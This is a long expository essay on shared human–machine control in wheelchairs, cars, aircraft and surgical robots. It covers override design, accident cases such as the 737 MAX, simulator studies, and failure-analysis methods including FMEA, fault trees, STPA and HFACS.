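Clearer displays can make failures easier to understand, but not equally for every kind of automation. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that showed what the automation was doing. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but a third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures. It may be easier to show that a valve is closing than to explain a long sequence of actions and what will follow.

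Practice without assistance is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. The case for such practice rests mainly on research about forgetting, which suggests that people lose step-by-step procedures faster than continuous skills such as steering. Many emergency actions are procedures, including cutting power to a trim motor or freeing a locked surgical gripper. An hour of smooth manual flying would do little to refresh these procedures, so people need to practice them separately.

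Wheelchair users who cannot safely practise driving without assistance could still practise stopping. A therapist holding a second stop switch could turn off the steering assistance in an open room, at low speed and at a moment the user does not expect. This would test whether the user notices the loss and can reach their own stop switch in time. It might also show, before a real failure, that the user's switch is in the wrong place.

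## Whether the person or the machine should have the last word

In the earlier wheelchair example, the machine's command had a weight (a) of 0.7, so a fault that held that command at 1.0 m/s kept the chair moving at 0.7 m/s after the user let go of the joystick. To stop the chair, the user would have needed a reverse command a/(1 − a) times as large as the machine's, or about 2.3 m/s, which was more than the joystick could give.

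If both commands have the same limits, the person can always stop the chair when the machine's weight in the average, a, is 0.5 or less, and the machine can always stop it when a is 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5, each can stop the chair but neither can move it against the other's command. Any other fixed weight gives one of them the last word in every dispute, whoever is right. Designers therefore need an override that is separate from the average.

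### How a person can override a machine

The most direct way to let a person override a machine is to have the machine apply a force that the person can overpower. In the driving simulator described in *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), a motor turned the steering wheel towards the angle the software had chosen. Drivers took control by gripping harder and stiffening their arms, and gave it back by relaxing. They didn't have to find a switch, and they could feel the motor push against them when the software had chosen a different angle from theirs.

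Drivers can overpower the machine only while its force stays low. In one driving simulator, the software applied little force, but the motor could put 66 newton-metres on a steering wheel 38 cm across, which is about 350 newtons at the rim. A software fault that used the motor's full strength would overpower most drivers. A weaker motor would keep the force manageable even if the software failed.

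Some newer systems apply more force to the operator's controls as the risk of failure rises. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that works this way. The operator feels no assistance while the software rates a movement as likely to succeed. As the rating falls, the control arms push the operator's hands towards a safer movement, and the operator can push back. The software learned its ratings from recordings of successful and failed attempts, and it gives low ratings to movements unlike the successful ones. An operator trying to rescue a task after a fault may need an unusual movement, and would then meet the most resistance.

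A disconnect switch removes the machine's input, however strong that input is. But the person has to realise that the machine is at fault, reach the switch and then do the whole job alone. The machine can also disconnect itself when it detects a fault, which saves the person the first two steps but can return control without warning.

A cut-out can also respond to the person's force. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a light twist of the wheel, above 0.2 newton-metres, switched off a simulated car's automatic steering. The automatic steering gradually came back once the driver's force had stayed below that level for more than a second. The low threshold makes overriding easy, but a resting hand could trigger the cut-out, and a driver who relaxes too soon gets the faulty automatic steering back.

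An autopilot that stays connected when a pilot pushes against it can be dangerous. In 1994, a China Airlines A300 was about to land at Nagoya, Japan, when a pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing. The crew pushed the control column forward to continue down, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. In that mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough, but this aircraft did not have it.

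### The case for letting the person overrule

People often have information that the machine lacks. A surgeon can see that the saw is in the wrong place even when the computer's map shows it in the right one, and pilots can compare a suspect reading with other instruments. The false readings behind Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX crashes each came from a single sensor, while duplicate sensors on the same aircraft gave different readings. A human override also lets people respond to faults that no designer anticipated.

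Software can take the last word from the user without anyone intending it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, examined the method that Javdani and colleagues used to help people steer a robot arm. The software keeps a list of possible goals, estimates from the user's commands how likely each one is, and chooses the movement that is best on average. In a simplified case without obstacles, the robot can never leave the region between its goals. If a wheelchair worked this way and its listed goals were the bed, the desk and the door, the user could steer it anywhere inside the triangle formed by those three points. If a shelf began to topple, the user could not back away into a corner outside the triangle, however they moved the joystick.

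The same software is slow to respond when the user changes their mind, because its confidence in a goal keeps growing. Suppose each second of steering towards the door adds two points to the door's lead over the desk. After a minute the lead is 120 points, and the user must steer towards the desk for another minute to erase it. Aronson and Short propose giving older evidence less weight. If the software keeps only 80% of the lead each second, the lead never exceeds ten points, and four seconds of steering the other way reverse it. Four seconds is still far too long beside a kerb, so a user would need a separate way to stop.

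### The case for letting the machine block mistakes

The opposite case, for giving the machine the last word, rests on how often each is wrong. Suppose that in every 10,000 manoeuvres a driver makes ten dangerous mistakes and the machine makes one. If the mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree about 11 times, and the driver will be wrong in ten of them. A driver who overruled the machine every time would usually cause an accident that the machine would have prevented.

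*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) compared ways of dividing control between driver and software in a driving simulator. In one, the software disconnected the steering wheel from the car during an emergency so the driver could not interfere. In the others, the wheel stayed connected and the software pushed on it either weakly or strongly.

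Joost de Winter used the results in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a debate with two colleagues. He supposed that the software steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he would then expect 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Most of the extra collisions would happen when the software steers correctly and the driver interferes.

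De Winter adds that disconnecting the wheel would cause fewer crashes than sharing control even if the software crashed the car in a quarter of emergencies. By his totals, this can be true of the strong guidance only if drivers failed to escape at least 86% of its harmful interventions. If so, the strong guidance prevented more crashes than the weak guidance largely because drivers could hardly override it.

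The calculation also assumes a real emergency is already happening, whereas protective software runs all the time and can intervene when nothing is wrong. If a car meets one real emergency in every 1,000 hours and its software intervenes needlessly once in every 10,000 hours, one intervention in 11 is needless even if the software handles every real emergency correctly. Automatic emergency braking limits needless interventions by waiting until a crash is less than about a second away, when the driver has little chance of avoiding it.

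### Sharing or trading

David Abbink argued in the same debate that people should keep steering together with the machine as long as they are responsible for its mistakes. A driver who constantly feels the machine's force on the wheel learns what the machine does well and notices when it goes wrong. Abbink cites a 2008 simulator study by Frank Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

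De Winter replied that a complete sensor failure just before a curve is a rare coincidence, and that shared control offers little the rest of the time. In one experiment, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. They also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which probably offset some of the safety gain. The system's forces can be so faint that a driver cannot tell whether it is on.

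The third participant, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, pointed out that there is little evidence that keeping hands on the wheel keeps a driver attentive. The Michigan wheelchair trial supports his doubt to some extent. Xu and colleagues found that people steered only about a quarter as much under shared control as when they drove the chair themselves. The assistance gave them less to do, as intended, but also less practice at correcting it.

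Trading control has a clearer advantage in assigning responsibility. If only the person or the machine steers at a time, a manufacturer can accept liability for the periods when its system is driving. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz announced a system that drives on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h, lets the driver read the news, and gives ten seconds' notice before handing back control. When the person and the machine steer together, it is harder to say which of them caused a crash.

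But trading makes responsibility clear only if the manufacturer accepts its share. In a 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, people considered a crash that an attentive driver could have prevented after the automation suddenly failed. They blamed the driver more than the manufacturer. Abbink accepts that trading is better once manufacturers take responsibility for what happens while their systems are steering.

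Petermeijer concluded that whether to trade or share control depends on the surroundings and the time available. Trading suits simple environments where the machine can warn the person well in advance or stop safely by itself. Sharing suits more complex ones, where failures come suddenly and the person has to correct them at once. In the most complex, such as a crowded city centre, the person may have to steer alone. This hypothesis is plausible, but the curves he drew to illustrate it are not based on measurements.

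### What happened when the automation failed

Bhardwaj and colleagues had 11 people drive a simulated vehicle at 10 m/s along a road with ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the machine did not detect two others. Each person drove three runs under each scheme.

| Scheme | Hits: both could detect the obstacle | Hits: driver could not see it | Hits: machine did not detect it |
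|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers; machine takes over to avoid a collision | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Machine steers; driver presses a button to take over | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Both steer through the same wheel | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

The 19 hits are the only clear difference. The machine tried to steer around obstacles that the drivers could not see, but the drivers often refused to let go of the wheel. The machine was supposed to have final control, but the drivers were strong enough to override it.

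When the machine missed an obstacle, all three schemes worked about equally well. Supervising drivers left the centre line latest, on average 8.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 9.7 metres when driver and machine both steered and 11.0 metres when the driver had already been steering. At the speed they were driving, the 1.4-metre difference between supervising and steering together amounts to 0.14 seconds.

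Having two drivers also caused new mistakes. When driving alone, neither the people nor the machine hit any obstacle they could detect, but together they hit nine of the 594 that both could detect. The participants knew that faults were coming and faced four in each run of about 90 seconds, so the experiment shows little about how people respond to a failure after months without one.

The newer experiment by George and colleagues had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a two-way road in a virtual-reality simulator. At some point in every run with automation, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers who shared the steering with the car reacted sooner than those who traded it, used less peak force and kept a somewhat longer time to collision. The traded version gave no warning, unlike many real systems, and the experimenters used different signals to detect drivers'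 responses in the two modes, which may explain some of the gap in reaction time. Abbink co-wrote the study.

Drivers' sense of control would have been a poor guide to safety. They tended to report more control over the car in runs where they reacted more slowly, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected.

Sharing control does not necessarily feel easier, either. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a simulated robot that carries a camera for a remote user. The robot had no information about where pools of toxic waste were, so the user had to correct its path. In two studies of 20 people each, sharing control was no less demanding than switching between manual and automatic driving. In an earlier version, the robot went back to its own path as soon as the user stopped steering, and people described "fighting against the robot". The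 new version takes the user's corrections into account when it plans the rest of the route. A wheelchair that repeatedly turns back towards a hazard its sensors cannot detect would need something similar, because one lapse by a tired user could cause an accident.

Averaging the person's and the machine's commands can be dangerous. Fan and Kennedy (2025), in *Diffusion-SAFE*, give the example of a driver who swerves left around an obstacle while the machine swerves right. Either swerve would be safe, but the average of the two would send the car straight into the obstacle. Fan and Kennedy's software instead starts from the driver's predicted plan and gradually reshapes it into a complete plan of its own. It handed over control successfully in 93% of simulated attempts and 87% of attempts with a small race car. However, it relies on a map of the track to calculate what is safe, so an error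 in the map could cause it to steer the car into an obstacle.

### What carries over from cars

Abbink's argument depends on the operator feeling the machine's force, which many devices in this field don't provide. An Airbus A320's stick and an ordinary wheelchair joystick don't push back to show what the software is doing. The argument fits the Mako bone saw better, but the saw's arm resists only at the cutting boundary, so the surgeon gets little practice at judging when the machine is wrong.

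Abbink himself accepts that trading control works in airliners, because pilots are carefully selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have more time than drivers. Wheelchair users have none of these advantages, and they drive among doorposts and pedestrians. By Petermeijer's reasoning, they should share control. But a wheelchair is slow and can usually stop safely, so its software can block a dangerous command by braking, whereas a car might have to swerve. The user then briefly loses the power to move forward, which is much less dangerous than losing the power to stop.

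In surgery, letting surgeons override a virtual boundary protects the patient when the bone map has shifted, but it also means a slip of the hand can cause injury. The better rule depends on whether shifted maps or slips are more common, and the injury reports do not show that.

### When failing assistance loosens its own limits

Some systems adjust the machine's authority during a task, for example by offering more help when the pilot's workload rises. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, show how this adjustment can prolong a fault. Faulty assistance pushes the aircraft off course, which changes the pilot's workload. The software then adjusts its limits to the new workload and may keep allowing the faulty assistance.

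In their model, the command to the aircraft is a plain sum:

u = human command + assistance

Workload here is measured as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. To set limits that a fault cannot shift, the software simulates a second pilot and aircraft that start from the same condition but receive no assistance. The workload in this baseline sets the upper and lower workload limits for the real aircraft. A third limit keeps the real aircraft's motion close to the baseline's. At each moment, a filter changes the automation's requested assistance only as much as needed to meet all three limits.

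Switching the assistance off always satisfies the filter's conditions. With no assistance, the gap e between the aircraft and the baseline changes according to ė = Ae, where A describes how the pilot and aircraft behave together. If A is stable, a suitable measure of the gap never grows. The filter therefore always has a permitted choice and never has to keep faulty automation running.

Uzun and Yildiz simulated an F-16 pilot tracking a changing pitch target, with normal assistance and with four faults. The table shows the change in average tracking error (root mean square) compared with the pilot flying alone.

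| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Time the filter was intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily further off | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed, so it opposes the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The filter removed most of the harm in all four cases. With the reversed command, though, the pilot still did 11% worse than with no assistance, so a prompt disconnection would have been better. When the assistance was working properly, the filter also removed more than half of its benefit. Looser limits would preserve more of that benefit but let more of a fault through.

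### When switching off is dangerous

The guarantee holds only if the pilot and aircraft are stable without the assistance. Uzun and Yildiz assume they are, on the grounds that the pilot is well trained. If they are not, the choice the filter permits can be the dangerous one, because the gap can grow after the assistance goes off. For example, a gap of one degree that doubles every second reaches eight degrees in three seconds.

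The simulated pilot also has more help than "no assistance" suggests, because a separate feedback loop steadies the aircraft throughout and the filter never switches it off. Even without that loop, the aircraft in the published equations would settle by itself after a disturbance. The four simulations therefore do not test an aircraft that needs a computer to stay in the air.

For a wheelchair user, the unassisted baseline may be what the assistance is meant to prevent. In the hospital trial, the driver with cerebral palsy had far fewer safety incidents with LUCI than without it. A filter that kept his chair close to how he drives alone would treat most of the help he needs as a deviation.

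All four simulated faults were in the assistance command, and the aircraft's sensors worked perfectly. The 737 MAX, which Uzun and Yildiz cite as motivation, had a false sensor reading. If the filter received the same false reading, it would miscalculate how far the aircraft had moved from the baseline, and it might block correct assistance or let more incorrect assistance through. The baseline also requires the software to have the pilot's current plan, which a real pilot may change without entering the change. Because the baseline contains no turbulence, a strong gust could look like a fault in the assistance. The simulations also modelled the pilot with an equation that left out the startle reflex and fatigue.

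Designers can avoid part of the problem by separating the help a person can do without from the functions that keep the device controllable. A pilot could then disconnect the pitch assistance while several independent computers kept stabilising the aircraft. A wheelchair's off switch could bring the chair gently to a stop instead of leaving the user to steer unaided. Stopping is usually safe, but a user who cannot steer alone and is halfway across a road still needs enough assistance to reach the other side.

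## What a failure analysis has to cover

An override or a cut-out protects people only from failures that its designers thought of. Engineers look for possible failures before a device goes on sale, and investigators reconstruct what went wrong after an accident. The usual methods start from different places (a part, an accident, a command or a human error), so an analyst who uses only one can miss failures that another method would find.

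### Starting from the parts or from the accident

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every way each part of a device could fail and work out what would happen next. This is a thorough way to find single failures, including latent ones.

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is much weaker on combinations of failures, because engineers usually consider one failure at a time. The FAA warns that an FMEA of components typically covers only the dominant ways a part can fail. It might include a lost signal but not a wire that shorts on and off in a way the monitoring circuit cannot detect. The FAA considers a complete part-by-part analysis impractical for equipment built from modern microchips, so engineers often list functions instead of parts.

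Engineers build a fault tree by putting the accident at the top and working down through its possible causes, marking whether the causes must occur together or whether any one is enough. The smallest combinations that can cause the accident are called minimal cut sets. If a minimal cut set has only one item, that failure alone can cause the accident.

If the causes are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities. Suppose each of an airliner's three airspeed tubes has a one in 1,000 chance of icing up on a given flight. Multiplying gives a one in a billion chance of losing all three. But if the same cloud of ice crystals blocks every tube, the real chance is close to one in 1,000. Engineers add a common mode analysis to catch such errors by checking whether supposedly independent failures share a cause.

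Roderick and Carignan, in *Designing Safety-Critical Rehabilitation Robots*, note that fault trees also handle timing and backup systems poorly. Analysts can build trees only for accidents that someone has thought of. Roderick and Carignan listed the hazards of a powered exoskeleton for shoulder therapy, a machine about as strong as an average man, and then built a tree for each hazard. To bring timing into the trees, they counted any computer that missed a deadline as a failed component.

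Other researchers have combined methods too. According to Roderick and Carignan, Guiochet and Vilchis used both FMEA and fault trees on a robot for remote ultrasound scans, and Lankenau and colleagues added mathematical checking to fault trees for a self-driving wheelchair.

### Which part failed?

The mo-Vis joystick, which could skip its neutral check and drive a wheelchair off at power-up, shows how these methods work in practice. A short FMEA might look like this:

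| Part or function | How it fails | Effect at power-up |
|---|---|---|
| Stick sensor | Reads "forward" when the stick is centred | The neutral check keeps the chair still |
| Return spring | Leaves the stick pushed forward | The neutral check keeps the chair still |
| Neutral check | Does not run | None, if the stick is centred |

The chair drives off if the neutral check (the third row) fails together with either of the other failures, although each row looks tolerable on its own. A lap tray pressing on the stick has the same effect as a broken spring, but it may be missing from the list because it isn't part of the joystick. Engineers who listed only physical parts would also have missed the neutral check, because it is software.

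In a fault tree, the top event is "chair moves at power-up without a command". It happens only when the stick is off-centre and the software skips a check. Suppose the stick is off-centre at one power-up in 200 and the software skips the check at one in 500. If the two are independent, the chair drives off once in 100,000 power-ups. For someone who switches the chair on four times a day, that is about once in 68 years.

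But if a user's lap tray always presses on the stick, the first probability is 1 instead of 1 in 200, and the chair would drive off about once every four months. The group average, though accurate, is far too low for the person most at risk.

### How did a "move" command become unsafe?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of the 2016 surgical study, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts with how a system is controlled instead of with its parts. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they look for circumstances that would make it dangerous.

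For the wheelchair, the command that matters here is the one that tells the motors to move:

| How "move" can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller sends it when it should not | The user switches on the chair with a hand resting on the stick |
| The controller does not send it when the user needs it | The user restarts the chair on a level crossing, but the tray holds the stick off-centre and the neutral check blocks all movement |
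| The controller sends it too early or too late | The chair responds after a delay, when the user has already turned to speak to someone |
| The controller sends it for too long | The user relaxes, but a sleeve holds the stick forward |

The analysts then work out how each case could arise. A skipped check would explain the first row. The chair could also drive into a table with all its hardware and software working correctly, if the check finds the stick centred and the user's hand settles on it two seconds later. The controller measures only the angle of the stick, so it cannot distinguish a resting hand from a deliberate push.

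Repairing the neutral check would not prevent that accident. A designer could require a second action before the first movement, such as a tap on a switch, but someone who can move only one finger might not manage it. Limiting its speed to 0.5 km/h for the first two seconds would suit more users. The chair would travel about 28 cm in that time, compared with more than three metres at 6 km/h.

The level-crossing example shows that the neutral check can also create a hazard. An engineer who recorded only whether the check failed would count that event as a success.

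STPA diagrams can also include organisations. A manufacturer's instruction to install corrected software is a command too, and it can come too late. mo-Vis risked this when it left the update until annual maintenance.

In 2015, Homa Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to Raven II, a surgical robot that universities use for research. They then inserted faults into its control software to test how well it withstood the scenarios they had found. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues applied both STPA and the standard aviation process to an aircraft's wheel brakes, and reported that STPA found hazards the standard process had left out. A comparison by people with no stake in either method would be more convincing.

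*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) adapts STPA to cars in which the driver and the software share control. Carmakers have traditionally relied on the driver to keep a failure under control, but that assumption weakens as the car does more of the driving. Monkhouse tried the method on systems ranging from driver-assistance features to a highly automated vehicle. She describes it as a proof of concept that engineers still need to test in ordinary product development.

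STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so analysts who find 100 dangerous scenarios need other evidence to decide which ones to fix first. The results also depend on what analysts include in the diagram. If they leave out the lap tray, or the carer who switches on the wheelchair, they will probably miss accidents involving either one.

### Classifying human errors

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for accidents in US military aviation. Investigators sort the human contributions to an accident into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. In the joystick example, switching on with a hand on the stick is the unsafe act, and the user's inability to feel that hand is a condition that led to it. A therapist who never explained the risk belongs under supervision, and the manufacturer's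 maintenance schedule belongs under organisation.

This structure discourages investigators from stopping at the person who made the last mistake. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic used it on 69 serious surgical mistakes, such as operations on the wrong side of the body, and found 628 contributing factors, about nine per mistake. The cases show how much a single label such as "operator error" leaves out, although they were not robot failures.

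HFACS can only classify factors that investigators recorded. When Shappell and colleagues applied it to 1,020 accidents in US commercial aviation, most of the factors concerned the crew or their surroundings, and relatively few concerned supervision or the organisation. Perhaps organisations contributed less often, but investigators may also have examined them less closely.

SETP's flight-test talk *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* overstates the case when it says that HFACS and similar schemes "always focus on pilot error", given the other three levels of HFACS. But the criticism is partly fair for shared control, because HFACS has detailed categories for what people did and treats the machine mainly as part of their surroundings. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, an investigator could classify the first officer's short trim inputs as an unsafe act. MCAS's repeated nose-down commands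 would appear under "technological environment", although they were half of the exchange between pilot and machine.

### When the analysis assumes a prompt response

Engineers have to make assumptions about what the person will do when the machine fails, whichever method they use. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what Boeing assumed about pilots when it assessed MCAS. The table compares those assumptions with the two flights that crashed and the earlier Lion Air flight that landed.

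| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls | All three crews also had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings to deal with |
| Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength | The Lion Air first officer was pulling with about 100 pounds of force near the end |
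| Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls | All three crews trimmed, but on both accident flights they did not fully restore the balance |
| Pilots would follow the procedure they had memorised | One crew cut power to the trim motor and landed; one cut it and apparently restored it; one never cut it |

Even the crew that landed did not behave as Boeing had assumed. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return, then switched it off and left it off.

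Boeing had tested its assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, so the pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. The tests left out the stall warning and disagreeing instruments that a false angle-of-attack reading would also produce. They therefore showed how pilots handle unwanted trim by itself, but crews in service had to identify the trim problem among several others.

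Boeing rated the failure on the 737 MAX "major", a class with a limit of about one in 100,000 flight hours, because it expected crews to respond promptly. If a fault occurs exactly that often, and one crew in 100 responds wrongly and crashes, there is a crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. To stay within that limit, crews could respond wrongly to only one failure in 10,000. Two of the three crews known to have faced the 737 MAX failure in service crashed.

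The rating also affected the design, since the single-failure rule for catastrophic conditions would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

The assumed speed of response is also poorly supported. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, summarises a review by aviation authorities from several countries. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow at least one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers appeared to have turned this into an assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. But test pilots know which fault is coming, so their response times are a poor guide to those of an airline crew on a routine flight. The reviewers found no studies to support the assumption, and cited FAA experiments in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes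 minutes, to respond.

### What regulators have changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to improve designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Another was for the FAA to notify regulators abroad. Two called for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring those methods. The last two called for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once, and for rules requiring those systems.

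In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to use "realistic assumptions regarding the time for pilot responses". The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation and take account of scientific consensus. But the ban on certifying an airliner without them takes effect only after the FAA issues related regulations. According to FAA testimony on the US Department of Transportation website, the agency has completed a preliminary review of its rules and assumptions. FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in March 2025, reports closer scrutiny of assumed response times but doesn't mention any such regulations.

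The law also required airliner designs certified after December 2022 to have alerting systems that help crews set priorities. Congress then exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX, on condition that Boeing add another check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings.

The FAA's 2024 guidance is more specific than the version Boeing used. When a design depends on the crew's response, the manufacturer should verify that:

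1. the warning appears in all the relevant conditions;
2. the crew will recognise it;
3. the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time.

The FAA also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and to change the task or the system if the crew cannot do what is needed.

The agency still doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer can treat the crew's action as successful, which in a fault tree amounts to a failure probability of zero. An invented error rate would hardly be better, but manufacturers could repeat the calculation with several plausible rates and report the rate at which the result stops being acceptable.

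European regulators have taken a similar approach. EASA acknowledged that a "disparity may exist" between what manufacturers assume about crews and what crews do, FlightGlobal reports. EASA's 2022 memorandum sets out a structured way to check these assumptions, including how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure, according to ifairworthy's summary in *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*.

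Manufacturers are working out the practical details. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) covers how to anticipate crew errors. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) notes that official guidance calls for representative pilots but gives no detailed criteria for choosing them. Another industry document, on human behaviour in hazard assessments, had a target date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* lists it as a draft.

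No comparable effort exists for people who drive electric wheelchairs, although their abilities vary far more than those of airline pilots. A manufacturer that assumes a user can reach the off switch within two seconds should test that assumption with people who drive with their chin or breath.

### What incident reports leave out

Analysts can check their assumptions against reports of real failures, but the reports have large gaps. In the 2016 surgical study, manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. They can examine returned instruments and system data that a hospital may not have, so their accounts can be well informed, but they also have a commercial and legal interest in how readers understand the event.

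Many failures never reach the database. The malfunction rate calculated from its reports was only about a sixth of the average in studies by individual hospitals. Some reports are also mislabeled. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 that described a patient injury but were filed as a malfunction or "other". Only 54% of all reports included the type of surgery.

To turn a count of reports into a rate, analysts need to know how often people used the device. For 2004 to 2009, Alemzadeh and colleagues had to read the number of operations off graphs in the manufacturer's investor presentations. When sources disagreed, they chose the highest figure, which lowered the estimated risk. For electric wheelchairs, analysts would need hours of driving, preferably broken down by type of control and surroundings, but nobody publishes those figures.

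The reports also rarely show how an injury turned out. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report an event after learning of it and must add important information it receives later, but nobody has to examine the patient a year afterwards. A burn that scars a ureter, or a notch that weakens a thigh bone, may cause its worst harm long after the report is complete.

Individual hospitals see too few operations to fill these gaps. Injuries and deaths reached the FDA at a rate of 83.4 per 100,000 robotic operations, so the probability p for one operation is 0.000834. The chance of at least one event in n operations is:

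1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hospital would have to perform about 3,600 robotic operations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, which would take 12 years at 300 operations a year. After 1,000 operations, it would still have a 43% chance of having seen none, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its robot is unusually safe.

Injuries and deaths with a reported technical problem occur in about one in 3,900 operations, so counting only those raises the number of operations needed to roughly 11,700, or 39 years' worth at the same hospital. Comparing two robots takes far more data. If a new design halved the rate of 83.4, researchers would need about 56,000 operations with each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hospitals would have to pool their records to gather that much evidence.

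### What the machines record

Even flight recorders have gaps. They logged the opposing trim commands from the 737 MAX crews and MCAS second by second, but investigators had to infer from other data when the Ethiopian crew moved the switches that cut power to the trim motor.

Surgical robots also store data, including error codes and often the movements of the controls and instruments. Manufacturers often mention reviewing these logs in their reports to the FDA. However, the manufacturer usually holds the data, and no equivalent of the NTSB routinely collects and publishes them. Some hospitals also record video, sound and patient monitoring data in the operating room. Combining these recordings with the robot's log would show what the instruments did and what the team knew at the time.

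An ordinary wheelchair controller typically stores fault codes for a technician but keeps no continuous record of the joystick and motors. This is a serious gap for failures like the skipped neutral check, because the software would register a valid forward command and obey it, and might not log a fault code. Investigators then couldn't tell whether the software had failed or someone had pushed the joystick.

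A year of wheelchair driving data would fit on a cheap memory card. Recording ten two-byte values 20 times a second takes 400 bytes a second, or about one gigabyte a year at two hours of driving a day. Privacy is a stronger objection than storage, because the record would show when and how a disabled person moved around. To limit this, a chair could save only the minute before a sharp jolt, a fall or an emergency stop, much as cars save the last seconds before a crash.

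### What an adequate analysis needs

These gaps, and the accidents in all three fields, suggest ten things that an analysis of a mid-task failure should include:

1. A timeline with a common clock. On Qantas 72, the interval between two false readings determined whether the aircraft dived, so a list of events without exact times would have hidden the cause.
2. The person's commands and the machine's, recorded separately before the software combines them. The final motor speed alone cannot show who asked for it.
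3. The mode the device was in, and the mode the person believed it was in. Where those differ, a sensible action can look like a careless one.
4. Every alert, including false ones and ones that failed to appear. Testers should present them together, since the MAX simulations left out the alerts that competed for the crews' attention.
5. The recovery time in that particular situation, divided into detection, decision, action and machine response. This separates a slow response from a task that nobody could have completed.
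6. Whether a safe state was within reach and what entering it would have done, since stopping can itself cause harm.
7. The abilities of the actual user, such as strength, reach, sensation, vision and training. A fleet-wide average does not describe the person whose tray always presses on the joystick.
8. The organisations behind the device, including maintenance, staffing, training and earlier complaints. A committee whose advice appears in a report by the FAA (2022) recommended giving airlines the assumptions behind safety assessments and using the airlines' experience to check them. Hospitals and wheelchair clinics could do the same.
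9. Near misses, kept separate from failures that the design safely contained, along with the number of operations, flights or driving hours in which they occurred.
10. The lasting outcome, from a follow-up at a fixed interval such as one year. It should record what the person can no longer do, which a label such as "serious injury" does not show.

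## What studies of human behaviour have to cover

Researchers have to make the machine fail during use to measure how long a wheelchair user takes to reach the off switch, or how often a surgeon notices that the bone map has shifted. Manufacturers already test medical devices with users, but mostly to see whether people can operate a working machine.

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. It cites an experiment with a computer program in which samples of 15 people found an average of 97% of the known problems. An August 2026 revision left the agency's core expectations for this testing unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

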